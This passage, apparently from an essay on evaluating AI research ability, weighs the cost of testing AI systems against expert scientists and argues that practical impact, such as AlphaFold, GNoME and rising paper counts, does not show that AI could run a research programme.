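Most systems would not need the full test. If experts solve half the problems and a system solves a tenth, roughly 20 problems per side would probably reveal the difference. The academy could begin with a pilot of that size in each field and continue only if the system had a realistic chance of passing. It could also collect the experts' answers before choosing a system, so that the test would not be out of date by the time the experts finished. As long as the problems stayed sealed, the same answers could be used to test several systems.

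The objection is stronger if the test covers everything in Anthropic's definition, which includes tasks that last for weeks. A problem that takes an expert a month, or about 160 hours, would cost four to eight times as much as those in the calculation. Experiments on animals or materials would cost even more. The academy might have to settle for a few dozen long projects, enough to detect a large deficit but not to establish a close match.

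### Whether practical impact would be enough

Another objection is that nobody needs such a test. If AI systems produce useful drugs and important proofs, it may not matter whether they would beat a laureate at a 40-hour problem.

This is right for many decisions. A laboratory deciding whether to buy an agent should measure how much faster its staff work with it, as Nadgir and colleagues did. A health ministry should care about the drugs. Neither needs to know whether the agent could replace a great scientist.

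But impact doesn't establish Anthropic's claim. As Bisht and colleagues point out, people set the goals of both AlphaFold and GNoME, decided how to check the answers and interpreted the results. These successes therefore don't show that AI could run a research programme, because it would have to do that work too.

Common measures of impact can also rise while the range of research narrows. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. The range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.6%. More productive scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference in output. Either way, counts of papers and citations alone would have shown only the gains.

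Impact also takes a long time to measure. Independent researchers had made only 736 of GNoME's 2.2 million crystals when its creators published the results. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so they don't count as failures. Governments will have to plan before they know whether Anthropic's forecast was right.
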